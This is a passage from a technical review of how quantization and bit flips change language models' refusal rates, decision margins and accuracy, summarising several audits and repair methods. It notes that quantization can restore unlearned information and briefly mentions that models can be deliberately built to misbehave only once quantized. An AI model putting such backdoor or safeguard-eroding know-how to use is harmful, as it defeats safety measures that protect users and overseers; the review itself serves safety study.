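- Three shuffled copies keep the exact set of errors in each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights within the group.
- Three Gaussian copies replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of a matrix changes by the same norm as under rounding.
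- Two scaled copies add half of E and twice E.

Kaya also added E itself to the bf16 weights to check that the method reproduced the effect of the 4-bit build. In the table, loss is the fall in average log-likelihood per token on the original model's harmless replies. Shifts are in percentage points and are for the forced start in Qwen2.5-3B and the free start in Llama-3.2-3B.

| Build | Qwen2.5 loss | Qwen2.5 shift | Llama loss | Llama shift |
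|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| E added to bf16 weights | 0.144 | +4.8 | 0.038 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | 0.155 to 0.180 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.066 to 0.069 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | 0.138 to 0.178 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.061 to 0.067 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half of E | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
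| Twice E | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

Across the six random copies, the average shift was 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither significantly different from zero. If any perturbation of this size tended to make the models comply more, or less, the random copies would have shifted in the same direction as the 4-bit build. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

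The mirror image and the scaled copies support this conclusion. Let C(a) be the rate of compliance, or of harmful continuation under the forced start, when the error added is a times E. For small errors,

C(a) ≈ C(0) + s·a + c·a²

Only the s·a term changes sign when the error does, so half the difference between the shifts in the real build and its mirror image gives s, which is 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. Half the sum of the two shifts gives c, which is 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 for Llama. Neither mirror image's shift is significant on its own, but each mirror image differs clearly from its real build. From the mirror image to twice the real error, both models followed roughly straight lines, with slopes of 4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift might still be a general reaction that does not depend on the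 error's sign.

Likelihood, by contrast, fell whether Kaya added or subtracted the error, and doubling the error made the drop about six times larger. This roughly fits a first-order effect close to zero, with the drop coming mainly from curvature. If so, halving the error should remove about three quarters of the drop in likelihood but only half of the shift in refusal. That would explain why half of Llama's rounding error cut compliance by 5.8 points, more than half of the full effect, while likelihood barely changed.

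The shifts in the random copies averaged close to zero, but some were not small. One shuffled copy made Llama 7.3 points less compliant, and one Gaussian copy made it 6.5 points more compliant. The standard deviation of Llama's six random shifts is 5.0 points, so the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average, compared with nearly three for Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya's intervals for the difference between real and random errors account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of random errors. With six random errors per model, the effect of Llama's rounding error could still be at the strong end of the ordinary range for an error of its size. There is good evidence that the size of an error does not determine the direction of the shift, but weaker evidence that real rounding moves Llama further than random errors do.

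Llama's shuffled copies shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the shift from actual rounding, while its Gaussian copies averaged +2.5. Shuffling preserves the average error of each group, but independent noise does not, so these averages might cause part of the shift. With only three copies of each kind, the difference could just as easily be due to chance.

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) used similar controls on a harmless behaviour and found even larger swings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to prefer pandas. The lists never mentioned pandas, but the trained model's probability of naming the panda as its favourite animal was about 55 percent, compared with 17 percent for models trained on neutral lists. Rounding to 4 bits with the HQQ method raised the probability to 64 percent,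 while the NF4 method lowered it to 29 percent, even though their rounding errors differed in size by less than 4 percent. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights left the preference anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times as strong as before rounding.

A second experiment by Masud and Shefa suggests that how a model acquires a behaviour affects how stable that behaviour is. They trained other copies on text that openly praised pandas, and stopped when the preference was about as strong as in the first models. The same quantizers then changed the preference over a range about one fifth as wide. If refusal works in the same way, rounding could change it much more in one model than in another, even if both refuse equally often at full precision.

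The pattern of the error can matter much less for general ability. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes rounding activations to 4 bits after a rotation, which mixes the entries of each vector so that no outlier dominates. With the rotation, noise of the same size as the rounding error reproduced 81 to 121 percent of the damage to induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It reproduced only 59 percent of the damage to a retrieval task in Llama-3.2-3B, so the pattern still had some effect. The size of the error mattered more than its bias. Rounding up or down at random removes the bias of ordinary rounding but roughly doubles the squared error, and it performed worse than ordinary rounding in every model.

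### Other quantizers

If the effect depends on the specific error, other ways of rounding the same model should give different shifts. Kaya tested several, including AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M. AWQ and GPTQ store weights in the same format as the default build but use sample text to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M is a popular 4-bit format in llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, and Kaya compared it with a bf16 copy in the same program.

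| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Default 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.0 | +4.1 | – |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Bits per weight did not predict whether a build would shift forced-start behaviour. Q4_K_M and the default build with groups of 32 both use 5.0 bits, but only the default build shifted Qwen2.5-3B. Loss of likelihood did not predict this either, since MXFP4 lost the most likelihood of all the working builds of Qwen2.5-3B and did not shift its forced-start behaviour. But in 10.5 percent of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build failed to stop and invented the user's next message, which no other build in that test did.

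Q4_K_M still changed 15.8 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5 percent of Llama's, so it altered the models' replies despite its low shifts. The GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5-3B failed, losing 9.3 in log-likelihood per token, and Kaya left it out of the analysis. Any simple perplexity check would have caught the failure.

Similarity between rounding errors only partly explains the results. For Llama, the GPTQ error had a cosine of about 0.32 with the default error and produced about half as large a shift. The MXFP4 error was almost at right angles to the default error, with a cosine of 0.07, yet it moved Llama further in the same direction. Kaya found no measurement that predicts which builds will shift, and recommends testing each one against its original. That advice applies even to builds of the same model at the same bit width. The signs and sizes of the shifts come from three small models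 by two developers and may not hold for larger ones.

### Rounding and the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a natural place to look for a warning sign. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated this direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In 8-bit and AWQ builds, its cosine with the original direction was at least 0.99. In copies made by pruning, which sets many weights to zero, the cosine was between 0.34 and 0.90. They proposed that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the direction. However, they compared attack success before and after compression only for the pruned copies, and relied on earlier work for the safety of the quantized ones.

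Rounding can make a model refuse less without changing its refusal direction, by shifting its activations along that direction. To measure this shift, Kaya took each build's activations just before it generated its next token and projected them onto the original model's refusal direction. A lower projection should mean less refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B under the forced start, the 4-bit build lowered the projection by 0.80 and the mirror image raised it by 0.13. Applying half the rounding error lowered it by 0.36, and applying twice the error lowered it by 2.16. In Llama under the free start, the 4-bit build raised the projection by 0.13 and the mirror image lowered it by the same amount. The real errors therefore shifted both models' projections in the direction their behaviour would suggest.

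But the projection also fell in builds whose behaviour did not change. It fell by 0.66 in a Gaussian copy of Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.61 in the MXFP4 build, and neither was significantly more compliant. In the default 4-bit build it fell by 1.42 under the free start, where Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour did not shift. The correlation between the change in projection and the change in behaviour was −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama, which was barely significant. The Llama copy with twice the error had a lower projection even though it refused the most.

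*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar measurements. It studies rounding of the key-value cache, where a model stores what attention has computed for earlier tokens. At 3 bits, the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, and the paper links this to the collapse of refusal. But the total error was also more than four times as large in Qwen2.5-7B, which accounts for much of the difference. Comparing two models also cannot show whether the projection predicts behaviour, which Kaya was able to test across 14 or 15 builds of each model.

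Masud and Shefa found a similar mismatch between activations and behaviour. The direction that training had added for the panda preference kept up to 98 percent of its strength under 4-bit HQQ, but the preference itself changed markedly. One possible reason is that a projection averages over prompts, whereas a refusal rate depends on the prompts whose margins are small enough for the rounding error to reverse, so the same average movement could flip many replies in one build and almost none in another.

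## Which decisions quantization changes

Kaya's results come from three small models. Larger audits of quantized models conflict. At the same bit width, some builds refused as often as their originals, while others refused less than half as often. Part of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers made and tested the builds. The rest may depend on how close each decision was to going the other way before rounding.

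### Three audits

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared five quantized builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They tested the builds on 1,067 questions from a public safety set, keeping only questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal. Gemma-2-27B judged whether each reply was safe, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 92 percent of replies. The table gives the share of safe replies.

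| Build | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves a few important parts of each matrix unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama's 2-bit AQLM version gave more safe replies than its 4-bit QuIP# version, so using fewer bits did not always reduce safety.

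Part of the drop in safe replies at 2 bits came from incoherent output. Human annotators labelled a smaller share of replies as safe for Llama's 2-bit QuIP# build than for the original, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points of the drop, and gibberish or repeated text accounted for 5.6.

The choice of questions also changed the result. AWQ lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 0.6 percentage points on the public set and by 3.6 points on the 1,067 selected questions. Including many questions that every build answers harmlessly makes any loss of refusal look smaller in the overall score.

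Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found much larger losses in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Before quantization, the models complied with 0.3 and 9.2 percent of AdvBench requests. Three of the four quantization methods also train the model on sample text. With ten harmless samples, the compliance rates were:

| Method | Llama-2, 8 bits | Llama-2, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits |
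|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

Rounding is probably not the main cause of these losses, although the paper attributes them to quantization. With evenly spaced levels, the step at 4 bits is 17 times as large as at 8 bits, so rounding should do far less harm at 8 bits, but the 4-bit and 8-bit results differ by at most 2.3 points. The training is a more likely cause, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. When the ten training samples were harmful, the 4-bit Llama-2 builds complied with 71 to 85 percent of requests.

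The fourth method, AWQ, does not train the model, but the researchers tested it with sampling settings that weaken refusal. Under these settings, the original Llama-2 complied with 29.8 percent of requests, and AWQ raised this to 39.1 percent at 8 bits and 42.4 percent at 4 bits. Comparing 42.4 percent with the ordinary baseline of 0.3 percent would overstate AWQ's effect more than threefold.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covered the widest range of formats, with 45 quantized builds of six models, each with up to about seven billion weights. The table shows the largest change in the refusal rate, in either direction, among the builds in each format. The first six formats are for llama.cpp.

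| Format | Nominal bits | Builds | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

These figures use labels from a judge model. On a separate measure of direct refusal, Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. In nine of the 45 builds, direct refusal fell by more than 10 points while a score for the quality of ordinary replies fell by less than 2 points or rose. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with about 90 percent of the labels and did not change the classification of any of these builds, so the choice of judge does not explain the result.

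Knowing that a model was quantized with AWQ or GPTQ isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse less often. Kadadekar found that direct refusal in Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. Kaya found no comparable drop in AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model, but used different prompts and conversion software. Both found only small shifts under Q4_K_M.

Something besides rounding may have changed in the worst builds. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points on the quality score, and rounding would not normally improve a model that much. A different prompt format could affect both quality and refusal, though the paper does not test this.

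Details of the rounding can matter more than the number of bits. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options. At 4 bits, using one step size for a whole matrix changed 76 percent of its decisions, while using a separate step size for each group of 32 weights changed 5.5 percent. An 8-bit method in the PyTorch library changed 30 percent. Nearly all of those changes came from the output projections of the feed-forward blocks, and leaving these in fp32 reduced the figure to 2.9 percent.

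### How a decision's margin affects its chance of flipping

All three audits report net rates. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, instead counted individual flips in reward models. A reward model gives each reply a single score, and developers use these scores to choose between candidate replies. Each comparison has a margin m, the score of one reply minus that of the other. Suppose quantization adds noise ε, with mean 0 and standard deviation s:

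new margin = m + ε

The decision flips if the noise carries the margin past zero. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of m, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With s = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31 percent, and a margin of 3 gives Φ(−3), or about 0.1 percent. Even a margin of zero gives only 50 percent.

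The formula also shows how average accuracy can stay nearly flat while individual decisions change. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a margin of 0.5 and the other 900 have a margin of 3, about 31 of the narrow decisions flip and about one of the wide ones does. If the original model was right on half of the narrow decisions and all of the wide ones, about 15 of the narrow flips turn right answers into wrong ones and about 15 do the opposite, so they roughly cancel out. Accuracy then falls by only about 0.1 point, although 3.2 percent of the decisions have changed.

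Shewale and colleagues rounded the weights of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B to the 4-bit format NF4 and tested it on 2,985 comparisons. Rounding changed 119 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41 to 88.38 percent. This was the most balanced result among the 24 combinations of model and quantizer in the paper's main table, and accuracy fell in all 24. In the worst case, plain 4-bit rounding of a 0.6-billion-weight model changed 12.3 percent of decisions and lowered accuracy by 5.0 points.

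Quantization tends to lower accuracy because a model that is usually right has more right decisions than wrong ones that could flip. Among comparisons with margins below 2s, 68 to 84 percent of the original decisions were correct. A wrong decision was more likely to flip than a right one, but there were so few wrong ones that more decisions flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The strongest evidence that margins matter comes from testing the same build on different questions. Laya's median margin was 5.7 on test items similar to its training data but only 0.7 on questions from public benchmarks, where it was often close to guessing. Khan and Tiwari found that 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 changed 4.3 percent of its decisions on the familiar items and 21.4 percent on the benchmark questions. Of the 171 benchmark decisions that changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went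 from wrong to right, and the rest changed from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy again barely changed.

### Tests of the formula

Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, Shewale and colleagues found that 89 to 100 percent of flips occurred where the original margin was below 2s. In the 0.6-billion-weight model under NF4, 25 percent of comparisons had margins this narrow, and they accounted for 98 percent of the flips. In the 8-billion-weight model of the same family, only 7 percent of comparisons had such narrow margins. The flip rate on the standard test was correspondingly lower, at 1.2 percent compared with 6.8 percent in the smaller model. This fits Kadadekar's finding that refusal declined most in a one-billion-weight model.

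The formula is less reliable at predicting how many decisions will flip. When the researchers measured s on half of the comparisons and applied the formula to the other half, it predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For one 3-billion-weight model, it predicted that 5.2 percent of decisions would flip, but only 2.1 percent did.

The formula failed in the opposite direction for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general chat model used to judge which of two replies was better. The margin here is the gap between the logits for the answers "A" and "B". Plain 4-bit rounding flipped 37.6 percent of decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6 percent. Chat models used as judges also flipped some decisions with margins of 3s to 5s, where the formula predicts almost no flips.

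The noise may have heavier tails than a Gaussian, with many small changes and a few very large ones. The large changes would inflate s, so the formula would predict too many flips at narrow margins and too few at wide ones. The reward model measurements show heavier tails, but Shewale and colleagues don't explain why the formula predicts too many flips, and nobody has tested whether heavy tails also explain the judge's results.

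The formula also can't explain a large fall in the refusal rate. Noise that is equally likely to push a margin up or down flips any single decision at most half of the time, so if refusal were a single decision, such noise could remove at most half of a model's refusals. The 68-point fall that Kadadekar measured would then need a systematic push towards compliance, even if the original model had refused every request. In Kaya's controls, reversing the rounding error likewise changed the direction of the shift.

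The same quantizer can also worsen decisions in some models and improve them in others. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models correct solutions to mathematics problems alongside persuasive wrong ones. In one model family, NF4 rounding changed 73 decisions from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, so the models became easier to mislead. In another family, it changed 13 from right to wrong and 41 from wrong to right.

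Counting flips on a sample predicts how many decisions a build will change better than the formula does. With a sample of 200 comparisons, the count predicted the flip rate on new comparisons with an average error of about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The margin is more useful for finding which decisions are at risk of flipping. In a random pair of one decision that flipped and one that did not, the flipped decision has the narrower margin about 93 percent of the time.

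A flip may still have little practical effect. The NF4 build that lost only 0.03 points of accuracy chose among 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. It chose a different candidate from the original model on 50 percent of the problems, or 35 percent without counting ties. But the final answer differed on only 4.5 percent, because the different candidates usually had the same answer.

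### Shrinking or shifting margins

The formula assumes that noise moves margins up and down equally. Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed instead that quantization also shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. As Khan and Tiwari describe it, their model is

new margin ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below one, and it predicted flip rates for 16 language models. If b is zero, shrinkage alone flips nothing, because c × m has the same sign as m. But it leaves less distance for noise to cover. With c = 0.6, a margin of 3 becomes 1.8, and noise with s = 1 then flips the decision about 3.6 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

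Khan and Tiwari fitted the same line to Laya's margins. After rounding, they measured the margin of the original model's choice over its best rival.

| Bits | Slope c | Offset b | Noise | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

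The slope stayed close to one, so Laya's margins hardly shrank. The noise nearly doubled with each bit removed below 6, and at 4 bits and below the margins also shifted downwards. Part of this shift may be a side effect of the noise, because when several rivals change at random, the best of them is likely to be one that gained.

Margins shrank in some reward models. Under plain 4-bit rounding, Shewale and colleagues fitted slopes in one family that rose from 0.62 for the 0.6-billion-weight model to 0.95 for the 8-billion-weight model. Size cannot be the only reason, since Laya is smaller than all of these models and its slope was close to one. Allowing for shrinkage and an offset improved predictions in only 17 of the 30 combinations. Wu and colleagues' claim therefore seems to hold for some models and quantizers, but not in general.

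Margins can narrow before any answer changes. *HiFA4* (2026) compares three versions of a model, one with attention in bf16 and two with attention in a 4-bit format. On the TruthfulQA and HellaSwag questions that all three versions answered correctly, the simpler 4-bit version had noticeably narrower margins than the bf16 version. Accuracy scores don't capture this difference, but a further perturbation would flip the simpler version's answers more easily.

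### Rounding the attention cache

Quantizing the key-value cache leaves the weights unchanged but adds rounding error to what attention reads from earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Its main measure is the share of refusals, on a set of 520 AdvBench requests, that turned into compliance when the cache was quantized.

When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3 percent of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8 percent. The paper calls such losses silent because perplexity does not reveal them. This is true of Mistral-7B, whose perplexity rose by only 3 percent, but not of Qwen2.5-7B, whose perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Even the simplest check would have caught that failure. The measure classifies every reply as either refusal or compliance, so some of Qwen2.5-7B's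 lost refusals may have been incoherent replies counted as compliance.

The measure also counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so it misses new refusals. In a separate test, Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache largely stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 55 percent of the unsafe requests that it had previously refused, but its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2 to 85 percent.

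The split between exponent and fraction bits also affected refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point cache that had two fraction bits, and 7.1 percent with one that had three. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it lost 0.2 percent.

Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2 bits. The paper attributes such jumps to narrow refusal margins, but Gaussian noise alone would not cause one this large. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the quantization step 7/3 times as large. If every refusal had the same margin, a flip rate of 0.8 percent would mean a margin of 2.4s, and the larger step would reduce it to about 1.0s. The formula predicts about 15 percent of refusals would flip at that margin. Gemma's perplexity also worsened sharply at 2 bits, which suggests that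 the model broke down generally.

### Unlearned information and hidden behaviour

Quantization can also undo unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove particular information from a model, such as private or copyrighted text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which quantizing models restored up to 83 percent of the information that unlearning had removed.

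One possible reason is that unlearning moves many weights by less than a rounding step. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.03 and 0.04 both round to 0, so a change from one to the other disappears. But a small change can also move a weight across the boundary between two levels, which changes its rounded value by a whole step. Testing the unlearned model at full precision therefore doesn't show whether the information will stay hidden in a 4-bit version.

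As Kadadekar notes, earlier research has also shown that someone can deliberately build a model to misbehave only once it is quantized.

### Protecting refusal during quantization

The simplest repairs keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. For the key-value cache, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* proposes a diagnosis that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. The diagnosis first rounds the cache of one layer at a time to find the layer where refusal is most fragile. It then tests whether giving each channel in that layer its own step size prevents the damage. If it does, outliers in other channels were making the shared step too coarse, and quantizing in smaller groups should help. Otherwise, the remedy is to keep the fragile layers in 16 bits.

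| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Refusals lost, before → after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers in 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8% → 2.7% | about 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2% → 7.3% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 47% |

The right repair depends on the model. Quantizing in groups of 64 solved most of the problem in Gemma-2-9B, but Qwen2.5-7B still lost 88.2 percent of its refusals. Phi-3.5-mini needed protection in so many layers that the repair removed much of the memory saving.

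*Q-resafe* proposes training the quantized model on examples prepared using the original model, while changing only the weights that matter most for safety. Wee and colleagues object that this needs extra training data and leaves some weights at higher precision, which loses part of the efficiency gained from quantization.

Their own method changes how the software prepares the model for rounding. Ordinary quantizers try to reproduce the original's outputs as closely as possible. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, which is to keep the build's predictions away from those of the base model that had no safety training. This second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the base model differ most. They rounded weights and activations to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety:

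| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| Best existing method | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| With the added safety term | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

Perplexity was only 0.05 to 0.28 higher than with the best existing method, and preparing Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes instead of 22. However, the gains were small in two of the three models, and SafetyBench does not measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues gave the test to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed. The copy scored 73.9 percent, the same as the original, although its share of safe replies to open questions had fallen from 93.1 to 63.3 percent. A higher SafetyBench score is therefore weak evidence that a build still refuses harmful requests.

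Quantization can even strengthen refusal if the rounding settings are optimized for that purpose. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat in which fine-tuning had undone some of the safety training. They rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, using settings that kept the model's activations close to their original values on harmless requests but moved them further away on harmful ones. Averaged over fine-tuning sets with different shares of harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3 to 7.6 percent, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9 to 47.2 percent. Neither figure measures whether the model also began refusing harmless requests.

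## Single bit flips in stored weights

Radiation, electrical interference or wear can flip a bit in a memory chip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. When the bit belongs to a stored weight, the effect depends mostly on which bit flips. A flip can change the weight much more than quantization does, because quantization replaces each weight with a nearby level and so moves most weights only slightly.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

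In bf16, a weight of 1/64, or 0.0156, has an exponent field of 121, which is 01111001 in binary. Its sign bit and all its fraction bits are 0. Flipping one of its 16 bits has these results:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0157 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0234 |
| Sign bit | −0.0156 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.0625 |
| Third exponent bit | 0.25 |
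| Fourth to seventh exponent bits | 0.00006 or less |
| Top exponent bit | about 5 × 10^36 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives general rules for how much a single bit flip changes a weight. Flipping one fraction bit changes a weight by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting up from 0 for the lowest, multiplies the weight by 2^(2^p) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top exponent bit of bf16, p is 7 and the factor is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

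Only one of the 16 bits in a typical weight, the top exponent bit, can make the weight huge when flipped. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so this bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them enormous. In weights with magnitudes between about 0.00003 and 2, the next three exponent bits are all 1, so flipping any one of them pushes the weight towards zero. This is usually harmless unless the weight is a super weight.

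The fp16 exponent has five bits instead of eight, so a single flip can multiply a weight by at most 65,536. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1/64 into 1,024.

A bit flip can change an int8 weight even less. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) store each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a step size to give the weight. With a step size of 0.0039, the weight 1/64 is stored as 4. Flipping the top bit, which counts for −128, changes the integer to −124 and the weight to about −0.48. No single flip in the integer can move the weight by more than 128 steps. However, the step size is a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent would rescale every weight that uses it. Liu and Chen did not test flips in the step size.

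### How the error spreads or fades

Suppose the damaged weight is in a down projection and its input is 1. In fp16, flipping the top exponent bit adds about 1,000 to one entry of the residual stream. As in the earlier example, rescaling then shrinks the other entries to about 6 percent of their normal size, so the next block's input is almost entirely error. Attention carries the error to later tokens that attend to the corrupted one. The model also uses the same wrong weight for every token, so the error recurs throughout the text.

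In bf16, a single flipped bit can make the model's output useless. The rescaling step squares every entry, and the square of 5 × 10^36 is too large even for fp32, so the computer records it as infinity. Dividing by infinity turns the whole vector into zeros. The huge entry stays in the stream until the last rescaling step, after which all the logits would be equal and the model would assign every token the same probability.

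Smaller errors can fade. SiLU pushes large negative numbers towards zero, which can erase an error in the gate projection. Later layers add their own outputs to the stream, so a modest error makes up a shrinking share of it. Huang and colleagues found signs of this when they flipped one bit at a time in the results of a model's arithmetic while it chose its first token. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on the ARC science questions was between 81.3 and 82.2 percent when the flip was in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 percent when it was in one of the last three, where few layers remain to dilute the error.

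The position within a block mattered more. In the last block, flips in the down projection did the most damage in all three models that Huang and colleagues tested, lowering accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 7 to 10 points. Flips in the gate and up projections did the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that widening a vector spreads an error out, while narrowing it concentrates the error. A simpler possible explanation is that an error in the output of the down projection enters the residual stream at full size, while an error in the gate or up projection must first pass through the small weights of the down projection.

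### The average cost of a random flip

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B in fp16 on 13 benchmarks covering reasoning, multilingual tasks, mathematics and programming. In each run, they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. They did this ten times for every question, using greedy decoding so that any change in the answer came from the flip.

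The paper gives no overall average for the undamaged Phi model, but the model's 13 scores average 65.54 percent. That average fell by 1.6 points, to 63.97 percent, with one flipped bit in a weight, and by 3.6 points, to 61.92 percent, with two flipped bits in the same weight.

The timing of the fault also matters. On multiple-choice tests, the first token usually gives the answer, so later flips changed almost nothing. Scores fell more on programming tasks, which need long replies, because a corrupted weight affects every token. On the programming test HumanEval, the average score of the three models fell from 42.4 to 38.2 percent when a weight flipped while the model was reading the prompt. It fell only to 40.2 percent when the flip was in one intermediate result.

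One bit position could account for most of the average loss from a random bit flip. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an intermediate result, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0 to 62.8 percent. Flips in the other positions left it at 80.5 percent or higher. Phi lost 1.3 points on BoolQ when the flipped bit was random, and a 21.2-point loss in one of 16 positions would by itself average out to the same amount.

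Two smaller experiments support the finding that the exponent matters most. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) tested bit flips in the inputs to matrix multiplications during the training of a model with 60 million weights, and only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) flipped single fraction bits in the first ten layers of GPT-2, and perplexity rose significantly for only one layer. With ten layers tested, that result could be due to chance.

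Mixture-of-experts models were less affected by bit flips because most of their weights are not used for any given token. A bit flip lowered the ARC score of Phi-3.5's mixture-of-experts version by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. An error in the router can do severe damage by sending tokens to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1 percent of the weights.

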